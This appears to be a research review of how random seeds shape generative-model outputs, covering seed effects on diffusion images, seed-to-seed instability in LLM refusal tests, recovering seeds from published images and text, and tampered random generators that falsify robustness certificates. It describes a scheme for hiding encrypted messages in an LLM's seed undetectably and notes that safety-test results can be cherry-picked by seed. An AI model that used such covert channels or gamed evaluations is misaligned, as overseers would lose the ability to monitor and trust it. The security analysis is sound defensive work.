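The likelihood of a given feature is harder to predict for images. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), by Xu and colleagues, measured the effects of individual seeds across many prompts. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 2.0, which removes noise in many steps, and SDXL Turbo, which needs only one. They ran each model on 22,512 prompts with every seed from 0 to 1,023, producing about 46 million images in total.

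A classifier trained on 9,000 images per seed could identify the seed from the image alone. It only had to choose among the 1,024 seeds in its training data, so guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. On new images, it was right 99.99% of the time for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 99.96% for SDXL Turbo. Maps of the image regions it relied on did not show what distinguished the seeds.

People could see some of the seed's effects. Certain seeds tended to produce greyscale pictures whatever the prompt, and others added a border or a large white sky. The seed also influenced the main object's position, size and apparent distance. With the same seed, a horse stayed in roughly the same place when the adjective in the prompt changed. When a related model filled in a masked part of a photograph, some seeds led it to insert unwanted lettering more often than others did.

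Xu and colleagues also changed the seed partway through generation, saw no visible difference, and concluded that the initial noise matters far more than noise added later. This test may be weak evidence for that conclusion, because they used the DDIM sampler, which adds no noise after the start at its usual setting of $\eta=0$. At that setting, changing the seed partway through could not have any effect.

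Image quality also varied with the seed. Over 10,000 prompts, the best seed for Stable Diffusion 2.0 had an FID of 21.60 (lower is better) and the worst 31.97, and seeds ranked similarly on a second set of prompts. But a random mix of seeds scored 19.33 on another 10,000 prompts, better than the best single seed, presumably because FID also improves with variety. Restricting the mix to 65 "golden" seeds improved the score only to 19.05.

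The consistency across prompts matters more to an attacker than the quality scores. Someone who sets the default seed in a shared script can influence the style and layout of other people's pictures without knowing their prompts, but cannot choose the subject. Researchers have since measured how much the seed affects the picture compared with the wording of the prompt.

### Selecting and optimising the noise

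Mao Po-Yuan and colleagues had already found in 2023, as Xu and colleagues recount, that slight changes to the initial noise can greatly alter the image. Jiafeng Mao and colleagues found that certain patches of noise tend to turn into particular things, and edited images by swapping patches.

Others sample large batches of noise for a single prompt to find the tensors that work well. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that, in these searches, images often match the prompt only in specific, sparse regions of the noise space. An attacker can use the same search to find images that contradict the prompt by keeping the worst matches. The paper also notes that methods for making a model "unlearn" a concept generally ignore the noise. A developer who tests such a model with a handful of seeds could therefore miss the ones that still produce the concept.

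Most of the newer work aims to improve image quality, and some of it reduces the computation needed to search for good seeds. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate how good an image will be from the prompt and the initial noise, without running the denoising process. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) uses such a predictor to rank a pool of candidate noise tensors and generates an image only from the top one. An attacker could rank seeds the same way if they had a predictor for the feature they wanted. *Naïve PAINE* also reports that the best noise differs from prompt to prompt, so an attacker may have to repeat the search for each new prompt. This is compatible with the golden seeds, which were better on average over thousands of prompts.

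The gains from seed selection depend on which other methods the software uses. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) picks seeds by how the network attends to the main words of the prompt. The selected seeds raised a human-preference score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.13 to 0.31 when combined with a method that steers this attention during generation. The score rose only from −0.21 to −0.18 when they were combined with InitNO, which already adjusts the initial noise.

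InitNO belongs to a second family of methods, which optimise the noise. *Retrieval-Augmented Initialization with Dual-Guided Inversion for Flow-Based Inverse Problem Solvers* (2026) describes several of them. InitNO is guided by the network's attention during the first denoising steps, and ReNO by a score for image quality. NPNet trains a separate network to turn random noise into noise that suits the prompt, which avoids a fresh optimisation for each prompt. According to *Golden RPG* (2026), NPNet applies the same summary of the prompt at every position, so it cannot distinguish a red apple on the left from a blue cup on the right. The starting noise can also be chosen for variety. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) gets more varied images by starting from pink noise, in which neighbouring values are correlated.

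An attacker who can only choose a seed cannot use these optimised tensors directly, because almost certainly no 32-bit seed produces them. The attacker would need access to the generator, or software that lets users supply their own noise.

### Refusals that change from run to run

The choice of seed can also affect the result of a language model's safety test. Developers often send a model each harmful request on a list once and record whether it refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) examined how much such results depend on the run, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered 876 requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, at four temperatures with five seeds (42 to 46), giving 70,080 answers in total. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

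Across the 20 runs, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Those figures mix the effects of seed and temperature. The next table holds the temperature fixed and gives the share of requests whose label differed among the five seeds:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
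| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Decoding is greedy at temperature 0, so the seed cannot explain the changes there. Larsen attributes them to rounding differences on the GPU and to inconsistent labelling. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers for only 17.6% of the requests, and the judge labelled the identical answers inconsistently for nine of these 154 requests. The increase from temperature 0 to 1.0 is therefore a better guide to the seed's effect than the figures at 1.0 alone.

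How often labels change also depends on what counts as a change. Averaged over the models, the label changed for 24.9% of requests across all 20 runs. This fell to 11.4% when partial compliance counted as refusal and to 17.8% when it counted as full compliance. Requests for copyrighted text had by far the least stable labels, while the 15 requests about self-harm had almost perfectly stable ones.

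Larsen recommends more samples at higher temperatures. The calculation uses only Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge, and measures how often a small sample agrees with the majority label of the full set. At temperature 0, one answer is enough, agreeing 98.7% of the time. At 0.3, three answers reach 97.4%. At 0.7 and 1.0, three reach only 96.0% and 94.8%, so Larsen recommends all five. An evaluator who pools several temperatures should take ten. The advice for high temperatures is a minimum, because the full set there has only five answers, so a sample of five always agrees with its majority.

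The paper also warns that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. Its data support this for individual requests but much less for the overall refusal rate. At temperature 1.0, a single answer differs from the majority answer for about 10% of the 876 requests. If these differences are independent, the total number of refusals should typically vary by no more than about nine from seed to seed, or one percentage point. A developer who ran five seeds and published only the most flattering result would improve the reported rate by about one point. The improvement could be larger if one seed shifts many answers in the same direction, which can happen because a reused seed favours the same tokens at the same positions.

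### Services that accept a seed

Attackers who run a model on their own computers can set any seed and keep the model and software fixed. On a hosted service, their control depends on what the company allows and how often it changes its systems.

OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023 with *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). It promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" for two models. The Chat Completions interface still accepts a 64-bit seed, but OpenAI now marks the setting as deprecated and promises only a "best effort" to return the same result. A user reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* finding no way to set a seed in the newer Responses interface.

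Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* shows that best-effort reproducibility can fail even for short outputs. A model hosted by Microsoft wrote the opening of a story three times with the seed 42 and a limit of 50 tokens. Two versions were identical, and the third diverged after two sentences. Microsoft warns that longer outputs generally match less well, which makes sense because one different token changes the probabilities of every token after it.

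Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* makes the same limited promise for Gemini models. Cohere says more definitely that consecutive requests with the same seed should return the same tokens, but warns that model updates may invalidate a seed. Mistral AI simply calls the results of its seed setting deterministic. Anthropic restricts other sampling controls. Its documentation says that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a user changes the temperature, top-k or top-p from its default. An earlier version of the documentation warned that even a temperature of 0 would not make results fully deterministic.

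Seeds remain common in image services. According to Runware's *Seed*, roughly half of the image and video models on its hosting platform accept one. Midjourney accepts any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295, the full 32-bit range, according to its *Seeds*. It describes images made with the same seed as 99% identical in version 8.1, but tells users not to rely on a seed from one session to the next. Adobe makes the strongest promise, telling developers in *Understanding Firefly API Seeds* that the same seed, prompt and presets will produce the same image every time. Firefly also returns the seed with each finished image, so users can reuse the seed of an image they like even if they didn't set one themselves.

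## Recovering the seed from a finished image or text, 2025 to 2026

A user who keeps a seed private may still reveal it by publishing the output. An observer with a copy of the model can try every possible seed and check which one fits the output. Two studies led by Felix Mächtle at the University of Lübeck did this, first for images and then for text.

### Short seeds in image software

The search is practical only if there are few enough seeds to try. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) found two faults in popular image programs that keep the number of seeds small.

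One is a narrow range. The reference program for Stable Diffusion 3.5 picked its seed at random from only 100,000 values.

The other fault, which is harder to notice, is that PyTorch ignores half of a 64-bit seed when it generates noise on an ordinary processor. According to the documentation for *torch.manual_seed*, the function that sets the seed, users can enter any 64-bit number. But PyTorch's generator on these processors, MT19937, starts from only the lowest 32 bits. The seeds 42 and 4,294,967,338 produce the same noise because they differ by 2³². A user who picks a random 64-bit seed therefore still gets one of only 4.3 billion noise tensors.

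| Program | Fault |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 reference program | Narrow range and 32-bit limit |
| Easy Diffusion | Narrow range |
| ComfyUI | 32-bit limit |
| InvokeAI | 32-bit limit |
| Hugging Face Diffusers | 32-bit limit in some configurations |
| AUTOMATIC1111 | 32-bit limit on macOS only |

On other systems, AUTOMATIC1111 probably avoids the limit because it generates the noise on the GPU, with a different generator. Security specialists have long known about this kind of weakness and list it as CWE-339, a small seed space. Between 2006 and 2008, a similar mistake in Debian Linux left encryption keys generated on those systems with only 15 bits of randomness. Prabhu and colleagues warn more generally that differences in how machine-learning frameworks design and implement their generators can make attacks possible.

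### Matching noise to a finished image

SeedSnitch, the search program of Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, needs the finished image, the model's encoder (the network that compresses pixels into the form the model works in) and the software's method for generating noise. It doesn't need the prompt. An attacker who doesn't know the model can often guess it, since only seven models accounted for the 50 most-liked uploads on the image-sharing site CivitAI in August 2025.

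SeedSnitch first encodes the image, which gives a tensor $z_0$ with $n$ entries. For each candidate seed $s$, it generates the initial noise $\epsilon_s$ and computes the mean squared difference

$$\mathrm{MSE}(z_0,\epsilon_s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{0,i}-\epsilon_{s,i}\big)^2 .$$

The seed with the smallest difference is its answer. SeedSnitch never runs the diffusion model itself, so each candidate costs very little computation.

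A very slight correlation between a finished image and its starting noise is enough to identify the seed, even though the two look nothing alike. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the noise for a 512-by-512 image has 65,536 entries. Suppose each seed's score is the mean squared difference between its noise and the encoded image, and both have variance 1. Wrong seeds then score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the lowest score among 4.3 billion wrong seeds should be about 1.94. If the image has a correlation of $\rho$ with its true noise, the true seed scores $2-2\rho$, so any correlation clearly above 0.03 singles it out.

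SeedSnitch also needs no training, unlike the classifier with which Xu and colleagues told 1,024 seeds apart.

In the first test, the researchers generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5, using random seeds from the narrow range. SeedSnitch tried all 100,000 possible seeds for each image and found the right one every time, in about 85 seconds per image.

They then turned to pictures that other people had posted on CivitAI. They summarise the outcome as 95% of seeds recovered in 140 minutes each, but this combines three separate results:

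- SeedSnitch picked the true seed out of 100,001 candidates for 95% of 895 images. The rate was 94% for the Large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, 98% for Medium and 100% for Turbo.
- About 95% of the seeds that users had posted with these images fitted into 32 bits.
- A search through all 4.3 billion seeds succeeded for all 50 images on which the researchers tried it. It took about 140 minutes per image on two server processors.

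The researchers had chosen those 50 images because the earlier test showed that their noise came from an ordinary processor. The 95% is therefore an estimate of how a full search would do on CivitAI images in general. The estimate seems reasonable, because the full search made no mistakes even though it had about 43,000 times as many wrong seeds to rule out. The images were ordinary JPG downloads, so JPG compression did not protect the seed. The researchers suspect that users had edited the images on which SeedSnitch failed, or had generated the noise in another way.

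To save time, the full search compares only the first 8,192 entries of each tensor, then checks the best candidates against 32,768 entries. It tests roughly 500,000 seeds per second. Some CivitAI users had seeds below 512, probably typed in by hand, and the search can try all of those in about a millisecond.

### From the seed to the prompt

Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues wanted the seed to steal prompts. People sell prompts on marketplaces such as PromptBase. An earlier study estimated that the top 50 sellers there earned about $187,000 in nine months of 2022. A thief can try to reconstruct a prompt by generating images from many candidate prompts and keeping the prompt whose image is closest to the target. With the wrong seed, even the correct prompt produces a different image, which makes the comparison unreliable.

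The researchers measured this unreliability using 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, they changed either the seed or a single style term, such as "cinematic lighting", and compared the new image with the original. The table gives approximate medians.

| Measure of difference | Style term changed | Seed changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference in the compressed space | 0.25 | 1 |
| LPIPS, an estimate of visible difference | 0.4 | 0.7 |
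| CLIP distance, a measure of difference in content | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The seed had a larger effect than the single style term on all three measures, though the CLIP results overlapped considerably. The test does not show that the seed matters more than the whole prompt.

An approximate copy of the noise doesn't help much, so a thief who wants the original noise has to find the exact seed. Once the copy's mean squared error exceeded about 0.1, it affected the image more than changing a style term did. The best attempt to reconstruct the noise from the image by optimisation had an error of 1.00, compared with 2.00 for unrelated noise.

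PromptPirate, the second half of the attack, starts from the recovered seed and a description of the subject. It creates 150 random lists of 3 to 12 style terms, generates an image from each and keeps the lists whose images are closest to the target. It then recombines and randomly changes these lists, and repeats the process for 25 generations. The search takes about an hour per target image on a high-end GPU.

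On 100 test images with a known subject, PromptPirate's prompts reached a visual similarity of 0.52 to the original, where higher is better. The best earlier method, Prompt Stealer, reached 0.47. When PromptPirate also had to infer the subject, its score fell to 0.40, against 0.37 for the best competitors. Prompt Stealer's prompts were closer to the original wording in both cases.

Seed recovery works extremely well, but it makes only a modest difference to the theft of prompts. When the researchers gave PromptPirate a wrong seed for 50 prompts, its scores fell by 5% on average. Their claim that the correct seed is essential is stronger than this result supports.

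### Longer seeds

Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues reported the faults to the developers and waited 45 days before publishing. Hugging Face acknowledged the report but planned no immediate change, and the developers of Easy Diffusion were discussing it. The other projects had not replied.

PyTorch already had an extension with cryptographically secure generators, but it doesn't solve this problem. In one mode, it takes randomness from the operating system and does not let users set a seed, which they need to repeat an image while adjusting the prompt. In the other, it encrypts the output of MT19937, which still starts from a 32-bit seed, so an attacker can run the same encryption for every candidate seed.

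The researchers instead propose ChaCha20, a standard cipher that can serve as a CSPRNG, with a 256-bit seed. They measured only its effect on speed. Generating the noise took about eight times as long, but this step makes up at most 0.037% of the total time, so the whole image would take less than 0.3% longer. They did not run SeedSnitch against it, and trying all $2^{256}$ seeds is infeasible. Even trying every 64-bit seed would take their two processors more than a million years.

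A long seed protects only people who choose it at random. Someone who types in an easily guessed number such as 42, or who posts the seed along with the picture, is as exposed as before. Switching to longer seeds also doesn't help with images that are already public.

Moving the noise generation to the GPU avoids the 32-bit limit of MT19937 but does not make it secure. In *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI*, Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2025) report practical attacks that need little computation on Philox, the usual GPU generator, and on the similar Threefry. They recommend a cryptographically secure generator and say its effect on overall running time is negligible.

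### Ruling out seeds token by token

A text contains no trace of noise to compare, but each token rules out some seeds. The method in *Steganography Without Modification*, by Mächtle and colleagues, applies to inverse-transform sampling as llama.cpp performs it. The observer runs the same model over the text and recomputes the probabilities at each position. They then know the interval $[l_i,h_i)$ in which the random number for token $i$ must have fallen. For each candidate seed $s$, they compute the numbers $u_i(s)$ that it would have produced and count the hits:

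$$H(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\,u_i(s)\in[l_i,h_i)\,\big].$$

If the observer knows the prompt and settings, the intervals are exact and the true seed hits all of them, so $H(s)=n$. The search succeeds if no other seed hits all $n$.

In the example of the cat, "sofa" had probability 0.3. Seeing it rules out about 70% of the seeds and leaves 1.3 billion. If the next two tokens had probabilities 0.5 and 0.05, about 32 million seeds remain. In general, a token of probability $p$ has a surprisal of $-\log_2 p$ bits, and each bit halves the number of wrong seeds. After a text with a total surprisal of $S$ bits, the expected number of wrong seeds left is about

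$$2^{32-S}.$$

With 32 bits, about one wrong seed still fits on average. With 40 bits, the average drops to 1/256, so the true seed is almost certainly the only one that fits. If every token carried one bit, 40 tokens would be enough.

Real texts need more tokens, mainly because many tokens carry almost no information. After "Barack", the next token is nearly always "Obama", so its interval covers almost the whole range and practically every seed produces a number inside it. If the average surprisal is 0.1 bits per token, it takes 400 tokens to get 40 bits.

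The observer also has to work out the tokens from the characters. "Hello" may be a single token or "Hell" followed by "o", and the two readings imply different intervals. Mächtle and colleagues' program follows each possible reading as a separate branch and drops the branch when no seed fits it. A list with one bit for each of the 4.3 billion seeds takes 512 megabytes, and every branch needs its own copy. The exact test will also discard the right seed if a rounding difference moves the edge of even one interval past the true random number.

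The researchers tested this on 750 texts of up to 500 tokens, 125 from each of six models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They used each model's default settings and limited the search to 100 seconds per text. It found the seed for 84.5% of the texts, in 34 seconds on average on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. The success rate ranged from 76.8% for Gemma 3 to 93.6% for Llama 3.2. It varied more between kinds of text, as the next table shows. The table's last column comes from a separate set of texts and gives the share of tokens to which the model assigned practically all the probability.

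| Kind of text | Seeds recovered | Near-certain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| News in English | 97.3% | 5.2% |
| News in German | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| Stories | 92.7% | 3.9% |
| Answers to medical questions | 80.0% | 8.1% |
| Computer code | 56.7% | 24.4% |

Mächtle and colleagues attribute the poor result on code to its many near-certain tokens, such as brackets and indentation. Losing the average share of such tokens, about a quarter, would only raise the ideal 40 tokens to about 53, which is too small an increase to explain the result. But the share varied widely between programs, and the remaining tokens in code are probably quite predictable too. Of the 116 failures across all kinds of text, 44 ran out of time because there were too many branches. In the other 72, the search finished without finding a unique seed.

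The same approach works in principle for the exponential trick. The observer recomputes all the ratios for each candidate seed and checks whether the observed token has the largest one. Mächtle and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment but gave no success rates. This check takes more computation because each position needs a random number for every token that survived the filters.

### When the prompt is unknown

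Without the prompt, the observer can only estimate the intervals. Mächtle and colleagues ran the model with an empty prompt, with a generic instruction to continue the text, and with a prompt that GPT-4o guessed from the text. The empty and generic prompts worked slightly better than the guessed one, and the intervals estimated with them covered 68% of the true ones on average.

The true seed therefore misses about a third of the intervals, so the observer has to look for the seed with the most hits. The program also tries shifting the sequence by one token in either direction, in case it has split a word wrongly.

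A simplified calculation shows why length matters so much. Suppose every estimated interval has a width of 0.5, so a wrong seed hits half of them by chance, while the true seed hits 68%.

| Tokens | Hits for an average wrong seed | Hits for the luckiest wrong seed | Hits for the true seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | about 81 | 68 |
| 300 | 150 | about 205 | 204 |
| 700 | 350 | about 435 | 476 |

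The experiments followed much the same pattern, with recovery close to zero at 100 tokens, improving fastest between 300 and 600, and reaching 100% by 600 to 800 tokens for most combinations of model and kind of text. Searching all 32-bit seeds took about 12 seconds, plus the time to recompute the probabilities, which takes as long as generating the text. Code was again the exception, and the search never found the seed for code by Gemma 3 or Qwen 2.5.

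These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers used the temperature and top-k setting that had worked best in an earlier test, with at most ten texts per combination, and dropped texts that were too short. The best setting had a 74% success rate in the earlier test, which included shorter texts and searched only a million seeds.

That test also measured the effect of temperature. The success rate was 0% at a temperature of 0.1, at most 3% at 0.3, 17% to 19% at 0.5, 42% to 46% at 0.7, and 66% to 74% at 1.1. A low temperature makes likely tokens more likely, so each one rules out fewer seeds. In the example of the cat, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "mat" from 0.5 to 0.685 and reduces its surprisal from 1 bit to 0.55. Top-k made little difference to the success rate.

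Top-p also matters because llama.cpp skips the random draw whenever only one token is left. An observer who knows the prompt can see where this happened, but one who doesn't know it cannot tell which random number belongs to which token. The method for unknown prompts therefore requires top-p to be off, which is the default in several commercial services.

A low temperature, or top-p combined with a secret prompt, gives some protection, but both also change the text, which longer seeds don't do. At 12 seconds per 2³² seeds, one GPU would need about 1,600 years to search every 64-bit seed, but a company with 1,000 such GPUs could finish in under two years. This is a good reason to prefer seeds of 128 or 256 bits.

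### A message hidden in the seed

Mächtle and colleagues present seed recovery mainly as a way to send hidden messages. The sender encrypts a 32-bit message, uses the result as the seed, generates a text with unmodified software, and publishes it. The receiver recovers the seed from the text and decrypts it. The message can hold only four letters or one numeric internet address, but that is enough to point to a larger file elsewhere. Sending a 128-bit encryption key would take four texts.

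Text produced this way is an ordinary sample from the model. Other methods of hiding messages in generated text change how the program picks tokens, and a careless change can leave statistical traces. An eavesdropper with the same model could also recover the seed, but couldn't tell that it holds a message, because every text from llama.cpp has a seed and an encrypted message looks like any other random number.

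The receiver also needs the complete text exactly as the model wrote it, and the researchers did not test whether a message survives paraphrasing or cutting. At default settings, recovery would fail for about one text in six even if both sides knew the prompt. A sender could catch these failures by running the recovery before publishing, and then change the prompt.

The result also affects more elaborate systems for hiding messages, such as Discop and SparSamp, in which the sender and receiver share a PRNG seed as their secret key. Mächtle and colleagues conclude that keeping the prompt secret probably adds no real protection for that key, at least when top-p is off.

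### Why 624 tokens do not reveal the generator's state

If MT19937 starts from a long secret, a seed search does not work and the attacker would have to reconstruct the generator's internal state. You and colleagues consider 624 consecutive outputs enough for this. The outputs must be complete, because together they contain 624 × 32 = 19,968 bits, only slightly more than the 19,937 bits that determine the generator's future outputs. But a token reveals only the interval that contains the random number. In their own attack, You and colleagues read the state directly from the memory of the compromised program.

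In the harder case, the attacker sees only part of each output. Argyros and Kiayias faced this case in *I Forgot Your Password*, where they attacked websites that used MT19937 to generate password-reset codes. Each output bit of the generator is a sum, modulo 2, of certain bits of its earlier state, so every bit the attacker sees gives a linear equation. It takes 19,937 independent equations to determine the state. If only the first bit of each output is visible, the attacker needs 19,937 consecutive outputs. When the websites' software had reduced the outputs to smaller ranges, Argyros and Kiayias needed 27,000 to 33,000 equations because many were redundant.

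For a language model, the number of bits of the random number that an attacker learns from a token depends on where the token's interval lies. In the example of the cat, "mat" covers the range from 0 to 0.5, so the first binary digit of the random number must be 0. "Sofa" also fixes one digit, "floor" two and "roof" four. An interval from 0.4 to 0.6 would fix none. The average in this example is 1.3 digits per token, so the attacker would need at least 15,300 tokens from the same generator without a restart, assuming the sampler uses one 32-bit output for each token. The exponential trick is worse for the attacker, because the chosen token shows only which of many ratios was the largest and may not fix any digit of any random number.

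This is unnecessary as long as the software uses 32-bit seeds, because about 40 bits of surprisal are enough to identify the seed, and the seed determines the generator's complete state.

### Predicting later outputs

Neither study led by Mächtle tested whether a recovered seed can be used to predict the model's next output. Whether it can depends on how the software uses its generator between requests.

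If a program starts every request with the same fixed seed, an observer who recovers that seed once knows the random numbers for all later requests, and can compute the output for any prompt they know or can guess. If the program seeds its generator once and keeps using it across requests, the observer can still work out later numbers, but has to know how many numbers other requests have used in between, which is difficult on a busy server.

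Argyros and Kiayias faced the same difficulty with websites. Some servers started a new process, with a new generator, for every request. Others kept processes running, which preserved each generator's state, but divided requests among several of them. The attackers held a connection open so that the same process would answer up to 100 requests in a row, and then had to find that process again.

An independent random seed for each request prevents this kind of prediction, even if the observer recovers every past seed. vLLM gives each seeded request its own generator, so nothing carries over to the next request unless the user repeats the seed. But the new seeds must be unpredictable. If a program adds 1 to the seed for each new image, an observer who recovers one seed can work out all the later ones.

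## Tampered generators and insecure defaults, 2023 to early 2026

Cryptography offers a precedent for an attack through the generator. In the early 2000s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) pushed the standards agency NIST to include Dual EC, a PRNG based on elliptic curves, in a standard for random number generators. Researchers doubted its security by 2005 and soon suspected a backdoor, because whoever had chosen its constants could hold a secret number that let them compute the internal state from a short stretch of output. The security company RSA still made Dual EC the default in its BSAFE library. In 2013, documents that Edward Snowden leaked revealed Bullrun, an NSA project to covertly weaken encryption standards.

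Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, cite this history as a reason to take such attackers seriously. They asked what an attacker could do to a machine-learning system by controlling only its PRNG. Their attack targets an image classifier, not a generative model, and falsifies a certificate of the classifier's robustness.

### A false certificate of robustness

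A change too small for people to notice can make a classifier give an image the wrong label. Randomised smoothing certifies that no such change exists within a certain distance of the image. The program adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If that label has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no change smaller than

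$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the majority label. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In practice, the program uses a cautious lower estimate of $p_A$ and sets $p_B$ to $1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.58.

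The proof holds only for normally distributed noise. An attacker who changes the noise so that the same label comes up more often gets a radius larger than the true one, so harmful changes may exist inside it. In earlier tests on photographs, the chance of finding one was 17% at 1.5 times the true radius and 53% at twice the true radius. An attacker can also shrink the radius, which makes users distrust correct labels or use more computing time on certification.

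Dahiya and colleagues tested this on 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10, using 10,000 noisy copies of each to compute the radius. Their first, crude swap replaced the normal noise with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. This reduced the radius for 80% of the images and inflated it at least 1.5 times for 9%. They kept the scale setting at 0.25, which gives Laplace noise a standard deviation of 0.35, so the stronger noise may explain much of the reduction. The swap also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 75% to 59%. Anyone who monitored accuracy would notice this loss, though Dahiya and colleagues call it nominal. Half-normal noise, which has no negative values, inflated the radius at least 1.5 times for 28% of the images.

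The covert attack changes individual bits inside PCG64, the default generator of NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. NumPy uses the ziggurat method to turn each 64-bit integer into a normally distributed number. This method divides the area under the bell curve into 256 equal pieces. The lowest 8 bits of the integer select a piece, the next bit sets the sign, and the remaining 55 set the position within the piece.

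The skewness attack makes some negative numbers positive by clearing their sign bit. The positive-kurtosis attack halves the selected piece's number, which moves the result towards zero. Both attacks have a setting for how often they act. A third attack, on the 55 position bits, had little effect. Even its strongest version inflated the radius by a factor of at least 1.5 for only 4% of images.

The table compares the swaps with the strongest and mildest versions of the two better attacks. The untouched classifier labelled 374 images correctly. The inflation figures cover only images that kept their label.

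| Attack | Radius inflated at least 1.5 times | Largest inflation | Correct labels kept, of 374 | NIST frequency tests passed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace swap | 9% | 6 times | 282 | – |
| Half-normal swap | 28% | 76 times | 287 | – |
| Skewness, every negative number | 28% | 81 times | 287 | 0 |
| Skewness, every fifth negative number | 9% | 18 times | 363 | 299 |
| Positive kurtosis, every number | 26% | 41 times | 349 | 0 |
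| Positive kurtosis, every fifth number | 7% | 6 times | 369 | 309 |

Dahiya and colleagues stress that the attack can inflate robustness up to 81 times and is extremely hard to detect, but no single version did both. The version that reached 81 made every number positive, considerably reduced the classifier's accuracy and failed NIST's frequency test every time. The factor of 81 is also large partly because the true radius was tiny. With 10,000 copies, the procedure can certify a radius of at most about 0.80, so the true radius for that image must have been below 0.01. The mild versions are the more realistic threat, since they barely affect accuracy and still badly inflate the radius for a few images.

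### Why the randomness tests missed it

NIST's SP 800-22 suite contains 15 statistical tests for random bits. The frequency test, the simplest, checks whether zeros and ones are about equally common. The mild skewness attack clears one bit in every tenth 64-bit number on average, so a number contains 31.9 ones on average instead of 32. Whether the test detects this depends on how many bits it examines:

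| Bits tested | Average shortfall of ones | Standard deviation from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 156 | 158 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,563 | 500 |

The suite can detect the attack, but not at the 100 bits that NIST recommends as a minimum for this test, where the shortfall is too small to see. By this calculation, the test should fail about 70% of the time at a million bits. In the experiment, 299 of 1,000 runs passed at that length, while NIST expects at least 980 from a good generator. Dahiya and colleagues found that pass rates fell significantly only above 100,000 bits.

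Dahiya and colleagues also tested the numbers after NumPy had converted them to a normal distribution. The Shapiro–Wilk test, run on 5,000 numbers, easily detected the mild skewness attack. The mild positive-kurtosis attack gave a p-value of 0.045, above the alarm threshold of 0.01, so the test missed it. All six normality tests conclusively detected every attack only when run on 100,000 numbers, and at that size one of them also rejected the untampered generator. Dahiya and colleagues recommend running several tests on samples of about this size, on both the raw bits and the converted numbers. They say continuous testing is impractical because the NIST suite alone takes hours.

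Dahiya and colleagues' results for untampered generators call for some caution. MT19937 failed the frequency test in all 1,000 runs, which would mean that its zeros and ones are badly out of balance. Nobody has reported such a flaw in this heavily studied generator, so a more likely explanation is that the test program padded the 32-bit words from NumPy's version with zeros to 64 bits. The researchers also wrongly describe PCG64 as cryptographically secure.

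A larger sample reveals a distorted distribution, but an attacker who wants a particular image doesn't have to distort anything. They can save a tensor from an untampered generator and return it later, and that tensor will pass a test of its distribution. Comparing tensors from several runs would show the repetition. Neither check can detect an attacker who merely knows the seed, because they haven't tampered with anything.

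### Default generators and seeds

Weak defaults in many programs let someone learn the seed. In February 2026, Prabhu and colleagues published a survey of how the main machine-learning libraries generate random numbers and where their default seeds come from.

| Library | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | MT19937 on CPUs, Philox on GPUs | Operating system's randomness, or system time and process ID on Windows |
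| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system's randomness |
| JAX | Threefry | None, because the user must supply one |
| Keras | That of the underlying library | The fixed string "global_seed" |
| Keras within TensorFlow | That of TensorFlow | A number from 1 to 1 billion, drawn with Python's random module |
| NumPy | PCG64 | Operating system's randomness |

None of these libraries has a built-in CSPRNG, so an unpredictable seed protects the numbers only as long as nobody can recover the seed or the state from the generator's output.

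The entry for PyTorch on Windows is uncertain. Prabhu and colleagues' table lists the system time for Windows in general, but they say in the text that the problem affects only 32-bit versions, which few people now use for machine learning. The string listed for Keras also looks doubtful, since TensorFlow and JAX take whole numbers as seeds. It may be only the name under which Keras stores a seed.

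The range of 1 billion seeds in TensorFlow's version of Keras is a more concrete weakness, at just under 30 bits. An attacker could try them all in about 33 minutes at 500,000 seeds per second, the speed of the image search by Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues. The survey also credits PyTorch with seeding from the operating system but omits that its CPU generator uses only 32 bits of the seed.

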